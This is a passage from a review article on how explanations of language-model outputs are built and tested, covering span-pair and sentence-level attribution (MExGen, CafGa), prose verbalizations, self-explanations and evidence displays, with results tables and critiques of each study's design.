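| | Integrated gradients | 70.4 / 86.1 / 82.8 | 5.9 / 4.7 / 6.6 |
| BART, FEVER | Shapley | 59.4 / 67.0 / 68.8 | 6.7 / 5.5 / 7.2 |
| | Attention | 52.2 / 63.4 / 65.3 | 1.6 / 2.5 / 2.7 |
| | Integrated gradients | 57.6 / 71.0 / 70.2 | 0.7 / 1.3 / 1.8 |

Span pairs had the highest agreement in eight rows and token pairs in the other four. Part of this advantage does not come from the model. On FEVER, randomly chosen span pairs scored higher than random tokens, with 67.5% against 63.1% for BERT and 69.5% against 60.9% for BART. The real span pairs beat random ones in only seven of the 12 rows, and single tokens beat random tokens in two.

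A stricter measure is whether an explanation links the same parts of the two texts as people do. Span pairs beat token pairs on this measure in all 12 combinations, but scored only 19% to 57%. Finding words that people consider important is evidently easier than pairing them correctly.

Span pairs had the largest simulation gain in ten rows (the paper's text says nine) when symbols inside the input text marked the explanation. When the researchers listed the explanation after the input text instead, span pairs still had the largest gain in all six comparisons for BART, but in only two of six for BERT.

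The simulators were trained models, not people. Each had the same architecture as the model it imitated, learned from many examples with explanations, and saw the explanation for every test example. A simulator could pick up any statistical connection between the marked spans and the output, including ones no reader would notice. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that the results of such tests correlate with human results, but a gain of a few points for a simulator doesn't show that someone reading a handful of explanations would benefit.

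The models being explained also had only roughly 110 to 140 million parameters, far fewer than current large language models. Both datasets consist of paired texts, so the results may not apply to single texts, such as a restaurant review.

### Can people read trees and links?

The Yelp reviews used by Murdoch and colleagues average 160 words. For a review of that length, a complete tree that joins two pieces at a time would add 159 group scores to the 160 word scores. A developer investigating one wrong answer can follow the branch where the error arose, but a customer is unlikely to read the whole tree.

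Groups with gaps raise the same display problem as split constituents. Ju and colleagues show only the newly formed group at each level and say that people find the result easy to understand, but they report no test with readers. Showing only the strongest few links between two texts seems more manageable, but it may leave out too much. Sun later used span links to guide written explanations of a fact-checking model's uncertainty. The version that kept closest to the links was more faithful, but people rated the looser version more helpful. Sun suspects that fragmentary links omit context that readers want.

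Phrases found from the model are less likely than phrases based on grammar to hide a fault, such as a reaction to any mention of gnocchi. If "bland" and "gnocchi" don't interact in the model, HEDGE is more likely to separate them early, and "gnocchi" would then appear as its own cue.

The risk returns when a display shows only the top phrase. A single colour for "waste of good" hides that "good" is favourable by itself, and a single colour for a long span suggests that every word in it mattered, which the comprehensiveness results contradict. Unlike separate word scores, though, a link between a claim and its evidence shows which part of the evidence the model may have compared with which part of the claim.

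## Are sentences, or units the user chooses, better than words?

In a long text, scoring sentences takes less computation than scoring words, and the results are easier to scan, but no experiment seems to have shown that sentence scores help people understand a model better. The main argument for larger units is that they keep explanations of long texts shorter. A prompt can run to thousands of tokens. If each word of a 200-word answer had its own heat map over a 1,000-word report, the explanation would contain 200,000 scores.

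A sentence also states something, unlike a phrase such as "waste of good". But one colour for a whole sentence can hide the single word that mattered, just as one colour for "bland gnocchi" can. Some methods therefore split only the most important sentences, and some tools let users decide where to split.

### MExGen: score sentences, then split the important ones

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present MExGen, a method for explaining summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied text. It has five steps:

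1. **Turn the output into a number.** Attribution methods need a number that goes up or down when part of the input disappears, but a generated answer is text. A function called a *scalarizer* converts it.
2. **Divide the input into large units**, such as paragraphs or sentences.
3. **Score these units** by deleting some of them, running the model again and recording how the number changes.
4. **Choose which units to split.** The program rescales the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is +1. It selects units above a threshold, up to a fixed maximum.
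5. **Split the selected units** into phrases or words and score everything again, leaving the other units whole.

If the model's probabilities are available, the scalarizer can be the average log-probability of the original answer:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the shortened input, *y* is the original answer and *ℓ* is the length of *y* in tokens. *S* falls when the model becomes less likely to give that answer. Many commercial services return only text. For these, MExGen has the model write a new answer from the shortened input and measures how similar it is to the original. One such measure, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the tokens in the two answers.

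Suppose a model reads a four-sentence review and explains the customer's disappointment with "The gnocchi was bland." These illustrative figures show how much *S* falls when each sentence is missing:

| Sentence | Fall in *S* | Rescaled score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The staff were friendly. | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| The gnocchi was bland. | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| We won't order it again. | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Parking was easy. | 0.0 | −1.0 |

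With a threshold of 1/3, MExGen splits only the second sentence. The final heat map has separate colours for "gnocchi" and "bland" and a single colour for each of the other sentences. The top sentence always gets +1 after rescaling, however small its effect, so MExGen splits at least one sentence even if the model answered from memory and hardly used the text.

Scoring sentences first takes far fewer runs of the model than scoring every word. Deleting each word in turn from a report with 40 sentences of 20 words each takes 800 runs, while deleting each sentence takes 40. If MExGen then splits the top three sentences into words, it has 37 sentences and 60 words to score, which takes another 97 runs. The total is 137 runs, about a sixth of the 800 needed to delete every word. In an earlier version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues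 (2024) split at most three sentences per article for summaries and only one per passage for question answering.

If two sentences state the same fact, though, deleting only one of them may leave the answer unchanged, so both score low and neither gets split. MExGen offers two alternatives that delete several units together. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes only a few units at once and uses five or ten shortened texts per unit, whereas LIME by default uses thousands regardless of length. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values from combinations of nearby units, so it could still miss a repetition at the other end of the document. For both alternatives, as for deleting one unit at a time, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

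### How faithful is MExGen, and do people prefer it?

To test faithfulness, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of each text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed as they did so. A larger change means a more faithful explanation. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which works through a fixed tree of tokens, on eight combinations of model and dataset. The table shows four of them.

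| Model and dataset | C-LIME | Deletion of one unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, XSUM (news summaries) | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3, CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3, SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

All three versions of MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations, all but the last row. Simple deletion came close to C-LIME, which needs several times as many runs. MExGen also ranked the parts of the input better than the models did when prompted to identify which parts had mattered. Its lead was large for Granite 3.3, a small model (18.9 against 9.5 on XSUM), but slight for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail (14.1 against 13.5).

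These results don't show that sentences are better units than words. PartitionSHAP differs from MExGen in both its units and how it calculates scores, and none of the comparisons was between MExGen's mixed units and scores for every word.

The user study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2024) asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company for their opinions on pairs of heat maps for news summaries. When asked which heat map better explained how the model had produced its summary, 57% chose the one based on BERTScore and 35% the one based on the model's own probabilities, although the probabilities had given more dependable explanations in the automatic tests. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in those tests. They had no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP. The practitioners worked with language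 models, but their impressions still seem to be a poor guide to faithfulness.

The 2024 version also reports the study's only question about units, in which mixed units got 56.2% of the choices and whole sentences got 43.8%. The difference is not significant. No display in the study gave every word its own score.

### A sentence-level method that stops querying the model

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) collect about 20,000 responses from the model being explained. They use these to train a second, much smaller model to judge how well a prompt and a response fit together. They then use that model to train a third, which marks the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen sentence of the response. After training, explaining a response requires no further runs of the original model.

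Their version of LIME needs 1,000 runs per prompt, so the new method takes less total computation after 20 prompts. But their prompts average 15 sentences, so deleting one sentence at a time would take only about 15 runs per prompt. Compared with that method, the new one would take less total computation only after more than 1,300 prompts.

The faithfulness results are mixed. Rezaee and colleagues adapted the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, measuring how well the model could still produce the original statement when it was given only the selected sentences and when it was given only the others. The score is the gap between the two, and larger is better. On whether the new text implied the original statement, Llama-3.1 had a gap of 0.11 with the new method and 0.13 with LIME. On the statement's probability, the gap was 0.12 with the new method and 0.42 with LIME, while simply matching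 words between prompt and response scored 0.73. The trained models are also specific to one task, so a company would have to repeat the training for a different use.

### Do sentences make a model easier to predict?

The most striking result in favour of sentences comes from Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They formed 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage, from SQuAD 2.0. This is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage does not answer. Three models answered every question in the pairs.

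A different language model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the predictor. It received the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, and predicted the model's answer to the second question. It then made the prediction again with an explanation of the first answer added. The gain is the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

MExGen selected the most influential sentence in the passage and the most influential token within that sentence. A fixed template turned these into prose, stating, for example, that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence. Hong and Roth also tested two kinds of explanation that the models wrote themselves: a short justification given after the answer, and a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers.

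| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 | +13.8 |
| Top sentence and top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 | +8.6 |
| Top sentence and token, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 | +3.5 |
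| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 | +21.5 |

For Llama-3, showing the predictor the top sentence corrected 265 of its guesses and made 61 correct ones wrong, while showing it the top token corrected 58 and made 62 wrong. Showing three sentences raised the average gain to 16.9 points, but showing three tokens still added less than one point.

A sentence contains far more information than a token. Excluding template words, the sentence explanations averaged about 29 words and the token explanations averaged one. In one example, the model correctly named Arthur Woolf as the man who patented an engine in 1805. The top token was "Arthur", which the predictor could already see in the answer. A fairer test would have given both kinds of explanation the same number of words, as Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein did when they compared tokens with spans.

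Hong and Roth's token explanations also differ from a word-level heat map because they removed the token from its sentence. A heat map colours "Arthur" where it stands in the passage, so a reader can see the sentence around it. Their result is a good reason not to list important words without context, but it doesn't show that colouring whole sentences is better than colouring words within the passage.

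The predictor never saw the passage, so a sentence explanation gave it source text that might contain the answer to the second question. The sentence about Woolf's patent, for instance, also gives 1804 as the year of the invention. Any sentence from the passage might help in this way, and a randomly chosen one raised the gain for Llama-3 by 4.5 points. The top sentence's gain of 16.9 shows that the choice of sentence matters. But it may matter because the two questions often concern the same part of the passage. A search tool with no information about the model might find that part equally well, but Hong and Roth did not test this.

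They did run a related check on chains of thought, giving the predictor one model's reasoning when it had to predict another model's answers. The average gain was still 19.6 points, compared with 21.5 for a model's own reasoning. So about nine tenths of the benefit came from information about the passage or the question that helped predict any of the three models. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning behind the first answer already stated that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor dropped its guess of 1890 and correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

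GPT-5-mini made these predictions in place of people, and the size of the gain depended heavily on which language model was used. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama-3's answers instead, the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while chains of thought still added 17.9 and tokens still added nothing. Wording also mattered. Adding one token to the same sentence, which was still shown in full, cut GPT-5-mini's average gain from 13.8 points to 8.6 but made no difference to DeepSeek-R1. It is hard to know which predictor, if either, behaves like a human reader.

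In another test, Hong and Roth trained a small language model, which could read the passage, to imitate each of the three models with and without explanations. Training on sentence explanations changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, whereas training on chains of thought added 15.3 points for Llama-3 and 3.3 for Mistral. Learning from explanations differs from using them on the spot, but the result fits the suspicion that sentences helped GPT-5-mini mainly by supplying text it was missing.

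Sentences suit some tasks better than others. When a model finds an answer in a passage, the answer is usually in one sentence, so the sentence is a natural unit. It is harder for sentence scores to show that a classifier is reacting to a hospital's name or misreading a negation. Hong and Roth leave open whether their results extend to summaries, complex reasoning or human readers.

### Units that users draw themselves

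*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide what counts as a unit. The tool first splits the text into words, sentences or paragraphs, and the user can then make any stretch of text a separate unit. KernelSHAP scores the units by removing them in different combinations. For each shortened text, the tool collects ten responses from the model and counts how many contain the answer in question.

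In the main example, GPT-4o mini reads about a restaurant and a customer and has to decide whether to recommend the restaurant. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer loves steak but doesn't want to eat raw meat. The model correctly advises against the restaurant, and a developer wants to know whether it did so for the right reason.

Sentence scores give a rough answer. The two highest-scoring sentences contain the relevant facts, but the one about the restaurant also mentions the chef's first trip to France. The developer therefore separates phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" from the rest. These phrases get high scores, and the tool's measure of fidelity rises from 0.77 to 0.96. The measure combines two tests. One removes the highest-scoring units one by one, the other adds them to an empty text, and both track how quickly the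 output changes.

Drawing a few large units also saves time, because the tool has fewer combinations to try. But Boyle and colleagues point out that large units can obscure important details inside them.

In the first of two stages of testing, ten people used CafGa to explain a model's outputs on five types of task, from reviews to long articles. The six with machine-learning experience gave it an average of 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use, and the four novices gave it 3.0. Both groups said it helped them understand the model, and the novices' rating was slightly higher (6.3 against 5.8).

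Four experts then compared these explanations with automatic ones and chose the most helpful in each set of three. They picked the user-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The percentages fit 36 choices, divided 23, 10 and 3. User-made explanations did best on questions that required several facts, where the experts chose them 75% of the time, but tied with PartitionSHAP on finding errors in prompts.

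With four judges, one person's taste could shift the result considerably. The judges also chose what seemed most helpful and did not have to predict the model's output or find a fault. The result suggests that people like units that follow the meaning of a text, which is a finding about plausibility.

### Do users confirm what they already believe?

A user who chooses the units has already decided which parts of the text might matter. In the steak tartare example, the developer expected "signature and only dish" to be important, made it a separate unit and found that it had a high score. The score is evidence that removing the phrase affects the answer, but not that the model combined this fact with the customer's dislike of raw meat, because separate scores don't show how units work together.

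The boundaries a user chooses can also hide a classifier's fault. Someone who assumes that "bland gnocchi" led to a negative label might put both words in one unit. The unit's single score couldn't show which word had affected the label, so it would seem to confirm the user's assumption either way.

Boyle and colleagues included the fidelity measure partly to guard against confirmation bias, but it is a weak safeguard. Suppose the model's answer depends on four words in a 20-word sentence. To change the answer, the test has to remove all 20 words if the unit is the sentence, but only four if the unit is those four words. Because the measure counts words, the second explanation has higher fidelity, even though both identify the right place. We would therefore expect a rise from 0.77 to 0.96 just from cutting an important sentence more finely, so the rise doesn't confirm the user's theory about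 why the phrase mattered. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the scores and the test both depend on removing text.

Users can also define units to challenge a belief, for example by giving "gnocchi" a unit of its own. But they have to suspect the word first, whereas a word-level heat map scores every word. As a precaution, users could look at word scores or MExGen's automatic units first, but nobody seems to have tested whether this helps. A direct test would be to plant a known fault in a model and compare how often people find it with their own units and with fixed ones.

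### What current tools offer

Some tools already let developers choose the unit. The AI company Aleph Alpha's programming library can score sentences or units separated by a marker the developer picks. If the developer picks nothing, the default is the unit size that gives closest to 30 scores, according to Aleph Alpha's *Source code for aleph_alpha_client.explanation*. A long document would probably get sentence scores, and a short prompt might get scores for words or tokens. This keeps the display readable, but the unit then depends on the length of the text and not on what the user wants to find out.

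*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a display for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, an open-source program for inspecting models. The user selects part of a model's answer and sees a heat map of scores over all the text before it. The user can view scores for tokens, words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or units defined by a text pattern. Switching between these units takes little computation, because the tool calculates token scores from gradients and adds them up for each unit.

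Adding up token scores favours long units. Thirty tokens that score 0.01 each give a sentence a total of 0.30, while five tokens that score 0.04 each give a shorter one only 0.20. The longer sentence gets the darker colour, although its average token score is a quarter as high. It also covers more of the screen, and word length affected readers' judgements in every experiment by Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues. Tenney and colleagues warn that long segments will look more important than their scores imply. They did not find this a major problem in their own examples, but they did not test it with readers. MExGen's deletion scores avoid the bias from adding, but longer sentences still get a larger patch of colour.

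Their main example shows how a developer might use sentence scores. A prompt gives a model three worked examples of recommending dishes, and the model then suggests quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. The sentence-level heat map strongly highlights a line in the second example that correctly notes that onion soup contains onions, which the customer dislikes. The next line mistakenly recommends the soup anyway. The developer finds this mistake by reading on from the highlighted sentence, corrects the prompt and runs the model again. A separate tutorial, the Learning Interpretability Tool's *Salience Maps for Text*, describes the same approach for classifiers, in which the user forms a suspicion from the heat map and then tests it on altered texts.

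## Do prose, evidence or altered texts serve users better?

People rate written explanations well above word highlights, but explanations with higher ratings have not reliably helped people better predict what the model will do. Evidence, such as quotations from web pages, can help people check an answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached it. Altered texts show how a specific change to the input affects the output, but there seems to be little research on whether they help people make decisions. None of the three formats uses coloured highlighting, so word length and neighbouring colours can't distort how people read them.

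### Turning scores into sentences

Prose can convey the same attribution scores as a heat map. For the review "Friendly staff, bland gnocchi.", a user might read that "bland" contributed most to the negative label, while "Friendly" counted against it. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) describe three ways to produce such sentences.

The simplest method is a template with blanks for the highest-scoring words, such as "The words … and … are most important." Listing single words can break up phrases, so a second method searches for groups of words first. A program moves a window along the text and tries selections of the tokens inside it, with or without gaps. It keeps a selection if its average score is high relative to the strongest tokens in the text. It then joins selections that touch and puts the best ones into a template. The third method gives GPT-3.5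 the predicted label and the text with a score after each word, as in "definitely (0.75)", and asks for a brief explanation of the prediction.

A readable explanation can't mention every word, so Feldhus and colleagues measure *coverage*, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words the explanation mentions. In the restaurant review, the scores add up to 0.70, ignoring their signs. "Bland" and "Friendly" account for 0.60 of this, so an explanation that names only those two words has a coverage of 86%.

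Prose can also make an explanation less faithful, because the sentences may misrepresent the scores, which may themselves misrepresent the model. Templates mostly avoid adding errors because they copy words from the text, but GPT-3.5 did not. In explaining one film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", and it gave "group" and "growth" as reasons for a business label although their scores were among the lowest. It interpreted negative scores, which count against a label, correctly in all its explanations for news articles but in only 72.5% of those for film reviews, where it sometimes confused them with negative sentiment. Newer language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

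The researchers tested the explanations on ten people with a background in computational linguistics. Participants saw a text with one type of explanation, guessed the label a BERT classifier had chosen, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The texts were 80 film reviews, each positive or negative, and 120 news articles on four topics. All the attribution scores came from integrated gradients, and the templates in this test used the search method.

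| | Heat map | Template | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews: labels guessed correctly | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews: helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Film reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: labels guessed correctly | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News: helpfulness | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

GPT-3.5's prose got the best ratings for both film reviews and news, but on news it led to the fewest correct guesses of the classifier's label. The gap was wider for articles the classifier had labelled wrongly, where people guessed its label correctly 64.5% of the time with the prose and 70.2% with heat maps. Templates were easier to understand than heat maps for film reviews but not for news. Nobody made guesses without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any format helped.

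The better guesses for film reviews may not mean that the explanations described the scores better either. GPT-3.5 had the predicted label when it wrote the explanation. The researchers then deleted the label and similar words, but a remark that the reviewer "enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still reveals the label.

In a questionnaire, participants particularly valued the summaries of the text (4.75 out of 5) and the added associations or context (4.50). Attribution scores contain neither. Much of the prose's appeal therefore came from the language model that wrote it and not from the classifier it was supposed to explain.

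Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model to reproduce the classifier's label from the explanation alone. On film reviews it succeeded 94.3% of the time with templates and 81.3% with GPT-3.5's prose, and on news 91.9% and 69.2%. They take this as a sign that GPT-3.5's explanations are less faithful. But the two kinds of explanation were probably tested on different texts. GPT-3.5's figures correspond to 65 of the 80 film reviews and 83 of the 120 news texts used with people, while the template figures don't match any whole number of those texts. The researchers had deliberately chosen many texts that the classifier got wrong for that selection, 25% of the film reviews and 47% of the news texts. GPT-3.5's prose therefore probably faced a harder test, so the size of the gap means little, and its individual misstatements are better evidence that it is less faithful.

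### Why did people prefer prose for spotting fake reviews?

A larger experiment found a much stronger preference for prose. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* compares word highlights with written explanations of whether a product review is fake.

The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. Interviewees tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses, and to distrust excessive detail, contradictions and repeated recommendations. The researchers included these cues in a prompt and told ChatGPT 5.0 to classify a review and explain its decision in terms of what a reader would notice. They then used a second prompt to turn the result into a message for online shoppers, asking for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method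 that works backwards through a neural network and divides its output among the input words.

The 166 participants, who had all shopped online before, saw both explanations side by side for each of six reviews and compared them on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (prose much better). Cohen's *d* is the average rating divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call values above 0.8 large.

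| Rated quality | Average | Cohen's *d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The statistical tests treat all 996 sets of ratings as independent, although each person contributed six. This makes the results look more precise than they are, but the averages are so far from zero that the preference is not in doubt. The six results in the table also overlap. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96, so participants seem to have expressed one general preference several times. Only mental effort was clearly distinct.

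Many participants found the highlights confusing or arbitrary, because the colours marked words without giving a reason. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant", and others wanted fewer, better-chosen highlights. Some found the prose too long or repetitive and suggested shorter explanations with the main points emphasised. Several proposed combining brief prose with a few highlights.

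These complaints are useful to designers, but the experiment compared explanations of two different models. The highlights explained a classifier's decision, while ChatGPT explained its own. ChatGPT's prompt also specified which kinds of reasons to give. In one explanation, ChatGPT pointed out that a reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. Any reader can see that this contradiction is suspicious, but not whether it led ChatGPT to classify the review as fake. The researchers did not measure faithfulness, and they warn that persuasive explanations may be only loosely connected to what a model did.

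The highlights were also at a disadvantage in the published example because the highlighted review is in lower case with almost no punctuation, so it couldn't show the odd punctuation criticised in the prose. The researchers expect highlights to work better on tasks such as sentiment classification, where single words often indicate the label, than on detecting fake reviews, which use much the same vocabulary as genuine ones.

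Participants rated how helpful the explanations seemed, but the study did not count correct decisions. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so no participant saw a convincing argument for a wrong label, which is where persuasive prose could do the most harm. In the tutoring experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues, written reasoning increased over-reliance.

### Are models' explanations of themselves faithful?

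Language models can explain their own answers in prose without any attribution method, and many people now get explanations this way. They then have no attribution scores to compare with the prose. Sun warns that a readable but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide the model's faults.

Researchers can still check whether such explanations correctly predict the model's behavior. In one test, they add a hint to a question, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In another test, they ask the model to edit a text just enough to change the label it would give that text. If the model gives the edited text the same label as before, its prediction about its own decision was wrong.

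Models often fail the second test. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tried it on several sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, edits by the three smaller versions changed the label 64% to 67% of the time. On news topics, their edits succeeded only 31% to 38% of the time, and the largest of the three did worst. A model can also fail because it is bad at editing, so the test doesn't measure self-knowledge alone. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

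The researchers mainly asked whether compressing a model to save memory makes its explanations worse. On average, compression reduced faithfulness only slightly, by up to 3.9%. In a study with 48 people, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%. When a language model rated the same explanations, its ratings had little relation to people's, so automatic ratings are a poor replacement for human ones.

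Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested models' self-knowledge on a wider range of behaviour. They collected unexpected responses to real users' prompts, edited the prompts and recorded how the responses changed. They then trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each to predict whether a given edit would change its own behaviour.

Both models became much better at this, but only about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversation. In another experiment, a model trained on records of a second model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the second model did after the same training. The researchers therefore found no sign that a model has private information about why it acts as it does. A model's explanation of itself may be no more authoritative than a well-informed outsider's guess.

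Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. Qwen3.5-397B improved from 59% to 68% at recognising whether a hint had determined its answer, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. For other behaviours, the trained explanations helped weaker language models predict what the explained model would do, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also note that another team's training method gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Good results with hints may therefore overstate how well a model explains itself in general.

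A *natural-language autoencoder* produces prose from a model's internal activity by translating the numbers inside the model at a chosen token into a written description. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 access to this tool and to two others that read internal activity. None of the three helped it predict the effect of edits better than it could from the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A language model made these predictions, so the result doesn't directly show how people would use the tools.

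Prose explanations can still be useful when they don't describe the model faithfully. In Hong and Roth's experiment, chains of thought helped a language model predict other models' answers, though mostly by supplying information about the passage. A written reason can also suggest an edit for a developer to test.

### Showing the evidence

Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct may not need an explanation of the model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this by showing different groups different parts of the output from a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind. The assistant divides a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and judges whether the sentence is accurate.

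The task was to judge sentences from real responses by Google's Gemini models. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. People could add most where the assistant was unsure, so the main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of these. Ten groups of about 72 people each took part, and one group worked without help.

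The only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy was search results with selected quotations and no reasoning or judgement. When the assistant's hidden judgement was right, people were correct 79.3% of the time with this evidence and 71.3% without help (*p* = .009). When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference too small to count as a benefit, but there was no sign of harm.

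Adding the assistant's reasoning and judgement raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right. But when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help (*p* < .001), and the two effects largely cancelled out. Neither search results alone nor a debate format that showed one argument for each verdict made a detectable difference.

The overall benefit from evidence is uncertain and could be about four percentage points or about six. People who saw the evidence were right 73.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues give 69.3% for people without help, but the separate figures for that group, 71.3% and 61.5%, imply an overall figure of about 67%.

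The evidence also made people and the assistant more accurate together. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's judgement where it was confident and took a majority vote among people for the other sentences. Over all the sentences, this combination was 91.3% accurate when people had the evidence and 89.3% accurate when they had no help. The assistant alone was 87.7% accurate.

The benefit did not last into a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences (*p* = .647), and showing the reasoning, judgement and confidence score now lowered overall accuracy (*p* = .004). Short experiments with new users can therefore overstate a display's long-term value, because it may help beginners but do nothing for experienced fact-checkers.

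### Do people read the evidence?

Evidence can help only if people look at it. In earlier studies, 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links an AI system provided. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made reading easier by placing two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Participants could open each one with a click.

The 208 participants each saw eight claims, and the AI's verdict was wrong on half of them. They had five minutes to either use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. All three groups saw how certain the AI was. One group also got a written explanation of the verdict. A second got a written explanation of the AI's uncertainty that used the span links described in Sun's thesis. The third got only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty score.

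All but three participants opened at least one evidence document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's explanations in 51.8%.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
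| Participants who opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict (*p* = .164), and this did not depend on whether the verdict was right. But people without a written explanation were much more likely to open every document, so prose seems to have replaced some of the checking. That could save time when the prose summarises the documents accurately, but is risky when the prose is inaccurate. Some participants said they noticed faults in the AI's logic by comparing its explanation with the evidence.

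Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI whichever explanation they saw. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether people without it would have accepted more wrong verdicts. Jain and colleagues' experiment is a better test because it included people who worked without help.

The task may also have encouraged people to open the documents. The researchers told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable but left out the names of the sources. Many participants missed the names and looked for other signs of quality. Some trusted documents more when they contained statistics, even without knowing where the numbers came from. Real users might save effort by trusting a familiar source, or might ignore evidence from an unfamiliar one.

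Participants who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more (*r* = −.29) and the explanations less (*r* = .26 between trust and use of explanations). These weak correlations don't show which came first. Distrust may lead people to read the documents, or people may lose trust after finding a mistake in them.

### Evidence does not explain the model

A quotation can confirm a date in a model's answer even if the model answered from memory or relied on a different document, so it doesn't show which evidence affected the model. *Explaining the role of evidence in data-driven fact-checking* (Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether methods such as LIME and SHAP can score whole pieces of evidence, instead of single words, by their influence on a fact-checking model's verdict.

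Evidence of this kind suits factual questions. It helps little in checking whether "Friendly staff, bland gnocchi." is a negative review, because the review itself contains everything relevant. It also can't reveal that a classifier reacts to the word "gnocchi", or that a medical model reacts to the name of a hospital. The answer may be right and well supported in every case someone checks, and such a fault may cause an error only later, when the misleading cue appears in a different kind of text.

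### Altered texts: change the input and run the model again

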